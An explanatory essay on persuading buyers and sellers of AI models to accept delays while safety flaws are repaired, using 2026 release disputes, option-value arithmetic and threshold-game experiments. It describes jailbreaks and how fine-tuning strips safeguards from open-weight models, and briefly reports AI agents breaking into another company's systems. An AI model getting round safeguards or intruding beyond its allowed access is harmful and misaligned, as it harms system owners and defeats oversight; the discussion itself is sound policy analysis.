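# Persuading buyers and sellers to delay a dangerous technology while a safety flaw is fixed

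## What is a buyer being asked to do when told to wait?

In June 2026 the White House, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to release its next AI model first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 companies. Its other customers waited until the broad release on 9 July, which is described in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

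OpenAI accepted a delay, which is a postponement of release or use that is meant to end once somebody has dealt with a stated problem. People have asked for delays in many technologies, including nuclear plants and mobile-phone masts, and the difficulty is much the same each time. The product is ready and customers want it, but somebody has found or suspects a flaw that could do serious harm. Most customers cannot see the flaw, and some would never suffer from it even if it were real.

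The seller is whoever develops the technology or supplies it to buyers. Many firms get their AI models through cloud companies that resell them, and these resellers count as sellers too, because delaying the developer achieves little if resellers can keep serving customers. The buyer is whoever would use or deploy the technology, such as a company, hospital, airline, government or individual subscriber. Some of the buyers who have to wait care about safety themselves. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists "cyber defenders", who would have used the model to find and fix security flaws in software, among the people kept waiting by its limited release.

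A regulator is a public body that can order a delay or ask for one. A coalition is a group of sellers, buyers or governments that agree to wait together, or to make others wait, often because no regulator has the power or will to impose a delay. Outsiders take no part in the negotiation but can still be harmed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, US officials had in mind threats "ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse", and a bank or hospital could suffer such an attack without ever having bought anything from OpenAI. Harm to people other than the buyer and seller is called external harm, and it is why a deal that suits both of them can still be a bad one.

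### Four requests

What a buyer gives up by waiting depends on the request. The mildest request is to wait for a product that has not yet been released. This is a real loss but seldom a crisis, because the buyer can keep using what it already has. For example, a company that had planned to move a service to GPT-5.6 in June would have had to run it on an older model for a few more weeks.

A seller or regulator may instead ask buyers to accept early access, meaning release to a chosen group before everyone else. This can hurt a buyer outside the group more than a postponement of the same length, because a competitor may have access. Sellers sometimes choose this course themselves. The Information reported that in April 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, shared Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity capabilities, only with selected partners. The GPT-5.6 request combined early access for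 about 20 companies with postponement for the rest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" and that he objected to "the government picking the customers".

A recall withdraws a product that buyers already have. It is usually the most disruptive request concerning a single product, since the buyer may have trained staff on it or built other systems around it. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. The department used an export control, a legal restriction on who may receive a technology. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called this the first known American use of export controls of its kind. How much a recall hurts depends largely on whether the buyer has a substitute to use in the meantime. In this case, buyers could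 turn to Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale (Fortune, 2026).

The largest request is a moratorium, under which buyers go without a whole class of product with no set end date. An example is "No hospital may use any AI model for diagnosis until scientists understand these systems better."

Postponement, limited release and recall are easier to negotiate than a moratorium when they are tied to a repair. If the repair is expected to take three weeks, a buyer can estimate the cost of the delay, and somebody can offer to cover part of it. Comparable products remain on sale. The seller wants the repair finished at least as much as the regulator does, and nobody has to agree on whether the technology is good for the world. OpenAI's stated reason for accepting the limited release was similarly practical. It called the arrangement "the strongest path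 to broader availability in the coming weeks".

A moratorium gives the buyer no date to plan around, and there may be no one responsible for fixing the flaw. The buyer is giving up an unknown amount, so the argument soon turns to the value of the technology itself, where compromise is hardest. One advantage over early access is that a moratorium also binds the buyer's competitors, at least where the law imposing it applies.

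A recall can also amount to a moratorium. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that the fault behind the order was a narrow way around its safeguards, of a kind that every seller's models have. Applying the same standard to everyone, it said, would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by makers of frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at their release. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but for any technology, a delay "until it is fixed" is a moratorium if nobody knows how to remove the stated fault.

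### How AI models reach buyers, and whether they can be taken back

An AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the software that runs it. The developer sets these numbers by training the model. With most commercial frontier models, the file stays on servers the seller controls. Customers type into a chat window or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs on the seller's servers, and the customer receives only its answer.

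A customer using a hosted model never holds the product, so the seller can cut off one customer or all of them, whereas a manufacturer recalling a machine has to reach every owner. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 in the afternoon, Washington time, and disabled both models late the same day, though by its own account it was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Buyers may get no notice of such a fast withdrawal, but the seller can restore the model just as quickly and deliver a repair to every customer at once.

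None of this applies to an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The company cannot see who is using the copies or for what, and an improved version helps only if the people running the old one choose to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that once the weights are out, the risks spread across borders and irreversibly.

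In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published an open model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the files and reposted them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet".

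Requests to delay an open-weight model are useful only before its release. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses a danger line, and concede that if someone discovers the danger afterwards, only measures outside the developer's control are left. They report that security partners first tested the model GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, wider access through an API followed, and the weights were released only after the safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, co-wrote the framework, so this account is not impartial. But the order still makes sense, because releasing the weights is the one step the developer can't reverse.

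The largest open-weight models take a great deal of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But such a group can remove a model's protections and publish the result for everyone else.

### What there is to repair

In AI, the flaw that prompts a delay may lie in the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking unauthorized action, and the underlying model may be left as it is. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, according to the Reuters account in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Anthropic built Fable for the general public and lifted some safeguards for Mythos.

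OpenAI describes several layers of safeguards on GPT-5.6. OpenAI first trains the model to refuse certain requests, including ones in which the user disguises the purpose. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, then check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They examine an answer while the model is still producing it. If one detects a possible violation in a high-risk area, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation, and withhold it if the larger model judges that it breaks the rules. Suspicious activity can also trigger a review of the customer's account across many conversations, because a single question about a software flaw looks much the same whether a criminal or a security engineer asks it.

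That resemblance is why stronger safeguards have a downside for buyers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on the flagship version block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the blocked activity is legitimate, and it gave users a button to retry a blocked request on a weaker model. A buyer who waits for this kind of repair can end up with a somewhat less useful product than the one they were waiting for.

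A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some forbidden help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of it. The company reported that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. It also said that it suspects no seller can currently make a model perfectly resistant, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. If that is right, "repaired" has to mean that jailbreaks are narrow enough or hard enough to discover, and that the seller notices and stops them fast enough, rather than that none exist. Somebody has to set those thresholds.

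Open-weight models are at a disadvantage here too. Anyone who has the files can run the model without the classifiers, leaving only the safeguards the developer trained into it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples removed those safeguards as well. They point to a more durable defence, which is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A developer that discovers the need for this late may have to train the model again, and buyers would then wait far longer than they would for a classifier to be adjusted.

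### What the parties have to settle

Any negotiation over a delay has to answer four questions, whether or not the parties ask them openly.

1. Is the flaw real, and serious enough to wait for? Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed in the meantime. Anthropic and the US government disagreed on exactly this point. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor software flaws, already known, which other companies' models could find as well. Where nobody can yet tell who is right, the case for a delay may rest on the option value of waiting, the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. That gain should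 be largest where a release cannot be undone.

2. Who bears the cost of waiting? Buyers lose the use of the product and sellers lose sales, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders who pay nothing. The seller may get something back. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* pointed out that OpenAI gained some political cover, since the public would find it harder to blame the company alone for a model released with the government's involvement. Anything that makes refusing a delay cost more, or accepting it cost less, is leverage, and a subsidy to a waiting hospital is leverage just as a fine is.

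3. What stops others from filling the gap? OpenAI competes with other American companies and with increasingly capable Chinese open models. If buyers turn to a substitute with the same flaw, the outsiders are no safer and the seller that waited has lost the business. If the substitute is weaker or better protected, the delay may achieve its purpose even though buyers have gone elsewhere.

4. What ends the delay? An exit condition is the test, event or date that does so. GPT-5.6 went on general release after further testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, yet a White House official insisted that no permission "is required or granted" for such a release. Critics whom Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, cite complained that the government had published no criteria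 and offered no appeal. A buyer planning its July had no way to look up what the model still had to pass.

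## Why do buyers refuse to wait for a danger they cannot see?

A buyer can understand a warning, believe it, and still come out ahead by ignoring it. A small example makes this easy to see.

### An invented example

The numbers here are invented, and amounts are in thousands of dollars. A product is worth 10 a month to its buyer. Somebody has reported a flaw, and the seller needs two months to repair it. The buyer thinks there is a 20% chance the flaw is real. If it is real and the buyer uses the product unrepaired, the flaw will cause 300 in harm. The buyer bears 30 of that, through lawsuits and damage to its own business, and outsiders bear the other 270.

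If the buyer waits, it loses two months of use, worth 20, but prevents expected harm of 0.2 × 300 = 60. The delay therefore has a net benefit of 40 for everyone taken together. But the buyer's own share of the 60 is only 6, so it refuses to give up 20 to avoid a loss of 6.

The buyer and the regulator may agree on every number here. People who want a delay tend to respond to a refusal by explaining the danger again, but this buyer already accepts the explanation, so something else has to change before the buyer will wait.

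The buyer might become much more certain that the flaw exists. If p is the probability it gives to the flaw, it will wait without being persuaded when 30p is more than 20, or p is above two thirds. A buyer that bore the whole harm would wait when p was above one in fifteen (20 divided by 300). Our buyer's threshold is ten times as high because it bears only a tenth of the harm.

Making the buyer bear a larger share of the liability would also persuade it to wait. With p still at 0.2, the buyer waits if it expects to bear more than a third of the harm, since a third of 60 is 20. This works only on buyers who can pay. A company with assets of 40 can lose no more than 40, whatever a court awards against it, so its expected loss is at most 8, which is less than 20, and it still refuses to wait.

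Somebody can also compensate the buyer. Waiting leaves it 14 worse off (20 minus 6), so any payment above 14 is enough. The outsiders gain 54 from the delay, so they could pay the buyer just over 14 and still gain almost 40. But they are scattered, and most of them have never heard of the product, so in practice somebody has to pay on their behalf. The remedies can also be combined. If new evidence raises p to 0.4, the buyer's share of the expected harm rises to 12, and a payment of just over 8 is enough.

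### What a test is worth

Suppose a perfect test will show after one month whether the flaw is real. The buyer waits the first month, at a cost of 10. The test clears the product with probability 0.8, and the buyer starts using it. The test confirms the flaw with probability 0.2, and the buyer waits a second month, which costs another 10. The expected cost of waiting is now 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12, and the compensation falls from 14 to 6.

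| | No test | Perfect test after one month |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of waiting | 20 | 12 |
| Probability above which the buyer waits unpaid | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Share of the harm above which it waits unpaid | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Compensation that makes it indifferent | 14 | 6 |

The buyer needs no persuasion to wait during the second month, because by then it knows that it would lose 30 by using the product and 10 by waiting a month.

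The saving of 8 in this example is the option value of waiting. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general idea in 1974, for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. If one choice is irreversible and information about its consequences is on the way, even a planner who is indifferent to risk should count an extra benefit in favour of waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm considering a factory it could never resell should build now only if the expected return covers both the cost of the factory and the value of being able to wait for more information.

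That version gives buyers a selfish reason to wait. Adopting a product often involves work that the buyer can't get back, such as training staff and connecting other systems. Suppose a repair would force early adopters to redo setup work worth 30. Adopting now then carries an expected loss of 6 in repeated work on top of the 6 in harm. The total of 12 equals the cost of waiting for the test, so a buyer who stands to lose more than that will wait without compensation. A regulator might therefore expect less resistance from a hospital planning a two-year installation than from a subscriber who can start or stop in an afternoon.

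The buyer has a good counter-offer: "Let us use it while you run the test, and we'll stop if you find something." Suppose the harm builds up evenly, half in each month. If the buyer uses the product during the test, its expected loss is 5, made up of 3 from harm and 2 from the chance of having to stop. It would lose 12 by waiting. For everyone together, the expected loss under the counter-offer is 32, because outsiders are also exposed in the first month. Stopping would not help a company whose customer records were stolen in week two. That is true even with a hosted AI model, where the offer sounds especially reasonable because the seller can switch the model off within hours.

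### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology cheaply when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it has become slow and expensive.

In the example, going without the product cost the buyer 10 a month. Suppose that after two years of use the buyer has let go the staff who did the work by hand, so going without now costs 50 a month. Better evidence has also made everybody certain that the flaw is real. A two-month withdrawal would cost the buyer 100 and save it 30, so it still refuses, even though it no longer doubts the flaw as it did at the start. A delay before release would cost less, but that is also when the evidence for the flaw is weakest.

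There are two good replies to the claim that waiting is always better. One is that delay also harms people. The example counted only what the product was worth to its buyer, but other people may benefit from its use. A hospital's patients may get an earlier diagnosis, and a bank's customers are safer if its engineers find the holes in its software before criminals do. If each month of use is worth 20 to such people, on top of the 10 to the buyer, waiting two months loses 60 in benefits, which cancels the gain from the delay. If it is worth more than 20 to them, the buyer is right to refuse, though because of the benefit to others rather than to itself. These losses are easy to overlook because journalists can find a patient whom a faulty machine injured, but hardly anyone can identify a patient who would have recovered if the machine had arrived two months earlier. CBS News' *Will AI harm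 humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want AI slowed rather than stopped, in part because they expect medical and scientific breakthroughs from it.

The other reply is that people discover some harms only by using the product. A model's users, for example, try far more things than any team of testers can, so even testing as long as Fable 5's can't rule out a later jailbreak. If only use will reveal the flaw, nobody learns anything from a month's delay, so the expected loss from waiting goes back up from 12 to 20 and the option value disappears. Collingridge put less faith in forecasting than in keeping decisions easy to correct. "Wait while we run this test" is therefore a much stronger request than "wait until we know more".

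### Why buyers disbelieve warnings

A buyer needs strong evidence to raise their probability that the flaw is real from 0.2 to two thirds. The odds have to rise eightfold, from 1:4 to 2:1. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, a warning can do that only if the buyer thinks it is at least eight times as likely to come when the flaw is real as when it isn't.

Suppose a seller would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if the flaw were real, and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. On hearing the warning, the buyer raises its estimate of the probability that the flaw is real from 0.2 to 0.69 and decides to wait. Now suppose the buyer suspects that this seller likes to sound alarming, and would warn 30 percent of the time even if there were no flaw. Even if the seller is sincere, the same warning now raises the buyer's estimate only to 0.43, and the buyer goes ahead.

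Buyers have grounds for that suspicion, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also implies that it is very powerful. In April 2026, when Anthropic had given its Mythos model only to selected partners, Sam Altman of OpenAI discussed the decision on Core Memory's podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he called it "clearly incredible marketing" and compared Anthropic to somebody who builds a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Altman was talking about his main competitor, so his opinion also deserves some skepticism. His choice of figure is a little unfair too, since Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* reported that Anthropic had committed $100 million to helping the chosen organizations protect their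 systems.

By September Altman had changed sides. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that he supported Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for the industry to improve AI more slowly. Other executives suspected a commercial motive. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) quoted Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, as calling the campaign "a ninja move". Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block wrote that "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective". He supported independent evaluations but objected to limits that the leading AI companies negotiate among themselves. Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance felt "a bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them.

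A warning should be more believable when it costs the speaker money than when it earns them money. Several major AI stocks fell by 4 to 8 percent after Amodei's essay, according to an investor cited by Asianet Newsable. Shares in CrowdStrike, which sells protection against cyberattacks, rose by nearly 14 percent, so the people who profited most visibly that day were not the ones who had raised the alarm. The warning could still be self-interested, because a slowdown that binds everybody could suit whichever company is in the lead. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quoted President Trump asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He took their call as a sign that the danger was a hoax, though it could also be a reason to listen to them.

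Showing buyers the flaw is the obvious way to persuade them, but sometimes the proof is itself dangerous. A jailbreak is a piece of text, and if a regulator showed it to a few hundred sceptical customers, somebody would eventually misuse it. The same is true of details of an unrepaired flaw in widely used software. People asking for a delay therefore tend to say that they have evidence but can't share it, and buyers can't tell from this whether the evidence exists. Even the seller may not see the proof, as Anthropic complained in the dispute over Fable 5.

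Buyers also hear experts contradicting each other. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same month Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, told the president on stage, referring to the slowdown, that "we're not going to let that happen". This disagreement has very little to do with whether one model's safeguards are flawed this month, but a hospital administrator who has decided that the talk of extinction is overblown may dismiss the narrower warning too.

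Past alarms are another reason buyers refuse to wait. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English. It published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It then released larger versions in stages. In August two computer scientists from Brown University published a copy they had built themselves. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Sceptics still bring up GPT-2, which is weak by today's standards.

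The nine months may have been useful, because they gave other people time to study the model and prepare. But little happened after November either, when anybody could download the full version, which suggests the danger was small to begin with. Which explanation is right hardly matters for later warnings, because nothing happens whether a delay worked or the warning was mistaken. A buyer looking back can't tell the two cases apart, concludes that sellers raise false alarms rather often, and discounts the next warning.

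### Do real buyers disbelieve?

Business surveys from 2026 suggest that disbelief in the danger is not the main reason buyers refuse to wait. That September, the Yale School of Management held a closed meeting in Washington for several dozen senior executives, many from outside the technology industry, including the heads of the toolmaker Snap-on and the glassmaker Corning. In an anonymous poll, 93 percent of them said Trump was wrong to call the catastrophic danger of AI a hoax, according to jabarpos.id's *Ancaman AI Bukan Hoaks Ini Kata Bos Besar*, an Indonesian account of a Wall Street Journal report. The executives weren't a random sample, but most of them would buy AI rather than sell it.

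Many executives who worry about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, adopt them anyway. WitnessAI (2026) surveyed senior managers and found that 91 percent were concerned that agents increased their company's financial risk. But 70 percent were already using or piloting autonomous agents, and 64 percent thought the value outweighed the risks. WitnessAI sells security for such systems, so it benefits from this worry. Still, the invented example would lead us to expect this pattern, since WitnessAI asked the managers only about their own company's risk.

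The person deciding may also lose more from a delay than the company does. *A Path for CEOs on AI* (Associations Now, 2026) cites a survey by the software firm Dataiku in which 80 percent of chief executives felt that their jobs were at risk if they couldn't show clear gains from AI that year. In another survey it cites, by Boston Consulting Group, 61 percent said that their boards were rushing into AI. A two-month delay would take up a sixth of the year that a chief executive has to show results, and compensating the company may do little for that executive.

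Buyers do sometimes wait. Wakefield Research surveyed 300 executives at large American companies for the consulting firm KUNGFU.AI, which published the results as *C-Suite Leaders Admit Overstating Confidence in Their AI Strategy, New Survey Finds* (2026). Nearly four in five said their company had shortened or overlooked testing to move faster, but 88 percent said worries about governance, risk or ethics had led their company to delay or stop an AI project that looked profitable. Those were the companies' own projects, where managers could see the problem and set the timetable. Buyers are harder to persuade when both the warning and the product come from someone else.

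Price doesn't seem to slow buyers much either. When EY (2026) asked senior leaders at companies using AI tools how they were responding to the rising cost of running them, 29 percent said they were speeding up their rollout and 15 percent said they were slowing it down.

None of these surveys asked business customers whether they would accept a later release in exchange for a safer product, which is what a regulator would most like to know. Pollsters have asked the general public a similar question. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 55 percent of Americans said that slowing AI development would be good, and 13 percent said it would be bad. In an October Associated Press-NORC poll, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. These figures are not a forecast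 of what buyers will do. Most of the respondents are in the outsiders' position, and they favour a delay because they would carry much of the harm and lose little by waiting.

The best sign that the incidents of summer 2026 changed anyone's mind comes from businesses. In *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, Plumb (2026) reported on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. VentureBeat asked companies that use AI agents whether they let agents change live systems after automated checks alone, with no human review, or planned to within a year. In July, 75 percent said yes. In August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, 56 percent did. But the two surveys may have reached different companies, and Plumb connects the drop with doubts about the automated checks rather than with any one incident. The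 drop also concerns how companies use agents, and a company can bring back human review without pausing its use of the product.

Other evidence points to a smaller shift. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a September survey of 3,221 executives at large organizations in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Of those, 40 percent, or about a third of the whole sample, had changed their AI policy as a result.

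The share of Americans who think AI is having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives a margin of error of 3 points, so opinion may not have changed. The wish for a slower pace dates back to at least July 2023, when 72 percent of American voters preferred to slow AI down, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that in 2025, 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress. The pollsters worded their questions differently each time, so these figures don't establish a trend. Companies bought AI as fast as they could throughout the three years in which Americans expressed these views.

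### When everyone believes in the danger

So far, this section has treated each buyer's decision separately. When a disaster depends on what many buyers do, they have a further reason to refuse to wait, even if they fully believe the warning and would suffer from the disaster themselves. The best evidence for this comes from a series of laboratory games.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to every member of the group. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, everybody lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions,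 neither of which was binding. The economists had climate change in mind but didn't tell the students, and a chip can equally represent a week of waiting.

When the threshold is 150 chips and everybody knows it, the group's problem is fairly easy. Each student goes home with €32.50 if they all buy 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody buys any. A student who buys one chip fewer than 15 saves 95 cents, the €1 price less the 5 cents the chip pays back, but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold.

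Now the threshold can be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a wheel decides it after everyone has bought their chips. The group still does best by buying 200 chips, which would leave each student with €30. But a student who holds back ten of the €1 chips saves €9.50 and raises the chance of disaster by only ten percentage points, which costs that student €1.50 on average. Every student can work this out and knows that the others can too.

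When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the disaster, and in each of the two failures a single student had contributed far less than promised. When it was unknown, disaster was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 percent likely in the other four, which also suffered it after a spin of the wheel. On average, students facing the unknown threshold pledged slightly more than the others but contributed about half as much.

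In half the groups of each kind, Barrett and Dannenberg made the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, but this made no significant difference. Groups cooperated well without knowing how bad the disaster would be, as long as they knew how much was enough to prevent it. People who argue for a delay often concentrate on how terrible the harm could be, but in this game, at least, knowing that was less useful than knowing what would prevent it.

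One more €1 chip costs a student a net 95 cents and cuts the chance of disaster by one divided by the width of the range in which the threshold could lie. With €15 at stake, the chip is worth buying only if that range is narrower than 15 divided by 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

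| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation breaks down when the width of the range is between 10 and 20, close to the calculated cutoff. At a width of 10, all but six groups were certain to escape, and those six each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match the 2012 results so closely that they may come from the same groups, in which case only the results for the three middle ranges are new.

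These students played for real only once. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds, so everyone could see whether the others were keeping their word. Each player started with $40 and stood to lose 90 percent of whatever was left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

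Of the groups that knew the threshold was $120, 90 percent reached it. Of those that got no warning, 30 percent did. A vague warning ($84 to $156) raised that to 40 percent, and a precise one ($108 to $132) to 70 percent. With only ten groups of each kind, even the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be chance. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning reached the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although it would have cost each player just $22. Late information seems to help if it is precise, but it doesn't make people cautious.

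A game like this can isolate one cause, because the experimenter changes only the threshold. Not knowing how much restraint is enough can stop a group from cooperating when it otherwise would have, and there is no obvious reason why managers would be unaffected. But the game can't predict what share of hospitals or banks would wait for a repair. The players are mostly young people at a university, the stakes are tens of euros or dollars, and everyone in the group has the same money and faces the same loss. No regulator can fine them.

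The comparable case for a delay is a harm that depends on how many buyers wait. For example, a malicious program that spreads between hospitals may die out if enough of them have put off installing the flawed software. If the hospitals know that eight in ten must wait, each can see that its own refusal might ruin the effort, but if the number could be anything from two to ten, each can tell itself that its decision will hardly matter. Climate Central reported Barrett as saying that scientists can never reduce this kind of uncertainty about the climate to near zero.

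In some ways the students faced an easier decision than real buyers do. Nobody had to convince them that the disaster was possible, since the instructions included that fact. They also bore the entire loss, while the buyer at the start of this section bore a tenth of it.

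## What can a regulator or coalition offer or threaten?

The buyer in the invented example refused to wait because it would have lost 20 by waiting and saved only 6. Leverage works by changing one of those numbers. It ranges from measures that a buyer or seller can ignore with little loss to measures that are illegal to ignore. The strongest measure isn't always the best, because it may be slow, hurt the wrong people, or make the regulator lose something it needs.

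### Seven levers, from weakest to strongest

A regulator can publish what it knows about a flaw without anybody's permission. This may be enough to persuade a buyer that would suffer the harm itself, such as a hospital whose own patients are at risk, or a seller that depends on its reputation. It has much less effect on a buyer whose mistakes harm strangers. The regulator also needs staff to find out things the seller hasn't already made public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested GPT-5.6, has an operating budget of $15 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs $84 million to carry out the president's AI plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

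Governments are also large customers, and they can refuse to buy a product until the seller repairs it. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration, which buys cars for the federal government, to set safety standards for the cars it bought. Carmakers found it simpler to build one version than two, so several of the required features soon appeared on cars sold to the public. In 1966 Congress made safety standards compulsory for all new cars. Refusing to buy has less effect on a seller with many other customers, and very little when the government can't do without the product. Just Security described the US government as dependent on Anthropic during the Mythos affair, although the two were openly at odds.

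Paying the buyer to wait, or sharing the cost of the repair, works on a buyer who believes the warning but would lose money by heeding it. The payment can also take the form of practical help. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. A small bank with that kind of help has less to lose by waiting for a commercial product. Compensation fails when only the buyer knows what waiting costs, because every buyer then has a reason to exaggerate. Sometimes it fails because nobody can pay without embarrassment, as happened over South Korea's nuclear plant in 1975.

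Liability makes the buyer or seller pay for harm that outsiders would otherwise bear. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state's attorney general sue AI developers whose models caused or materially enabled a catastrophe, but the governor vetoed it. Lawsuits come only after the harm, but insurance can pose a threat earlier, because an insurer that expects to pay claims can refuse cover beforehand.

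Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) describes how insurers delayed a national vaccination programme without any legal power to do so. In the summer of 1976, American insurers refused to cover the makers of a new vaccine, and the makers would not supply it uninsured. Congress ended the delay in August by making the federal government answer any claims. The insurers lost their leverage once the government, which was richer, took over the risk. Vaccination began in October, but officials suspended it in December after some of the people vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disorder, which the insurers had not specifically foreseen.

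A government that can't control the product may still control something the other side needs. For AI companies this is mainly computing power. A handful of firms make the specialised chips and a few cloud companies rent them out, so governments could make access conditional on a safety assessment before release, as Just Security proposes. This would put strong pressure on companies that have no other source of computing power, but the pressure would weaken as alternatives appear. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has argued that restrictions on chips only buy time, because technology eventually gets past any chokepoint.

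A government can also deny market access to sellers that don't meet its conditions. This may move a foreign company that the government's other laws don't reach, but only if the company values the market enough to comply. Otherwise the company stays away, local buyers go without, and buyers elsewhere keep using the unrepaired product.

Under a ban, no buyer or seller can lawfully refuse to delay. Bans work best on hosted models such as Fable 5, and hardly at all on open-weight models that people have already downloaded. To impose a ban, a regulator needs evidence strong enough to survive a legal challenge and legal authority over AI, which few regulators have.

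### Powers to block and duties to report

Much of what people call AI safety law obliges companies to tell somebody something. Far less of it lets anybody stop a release.

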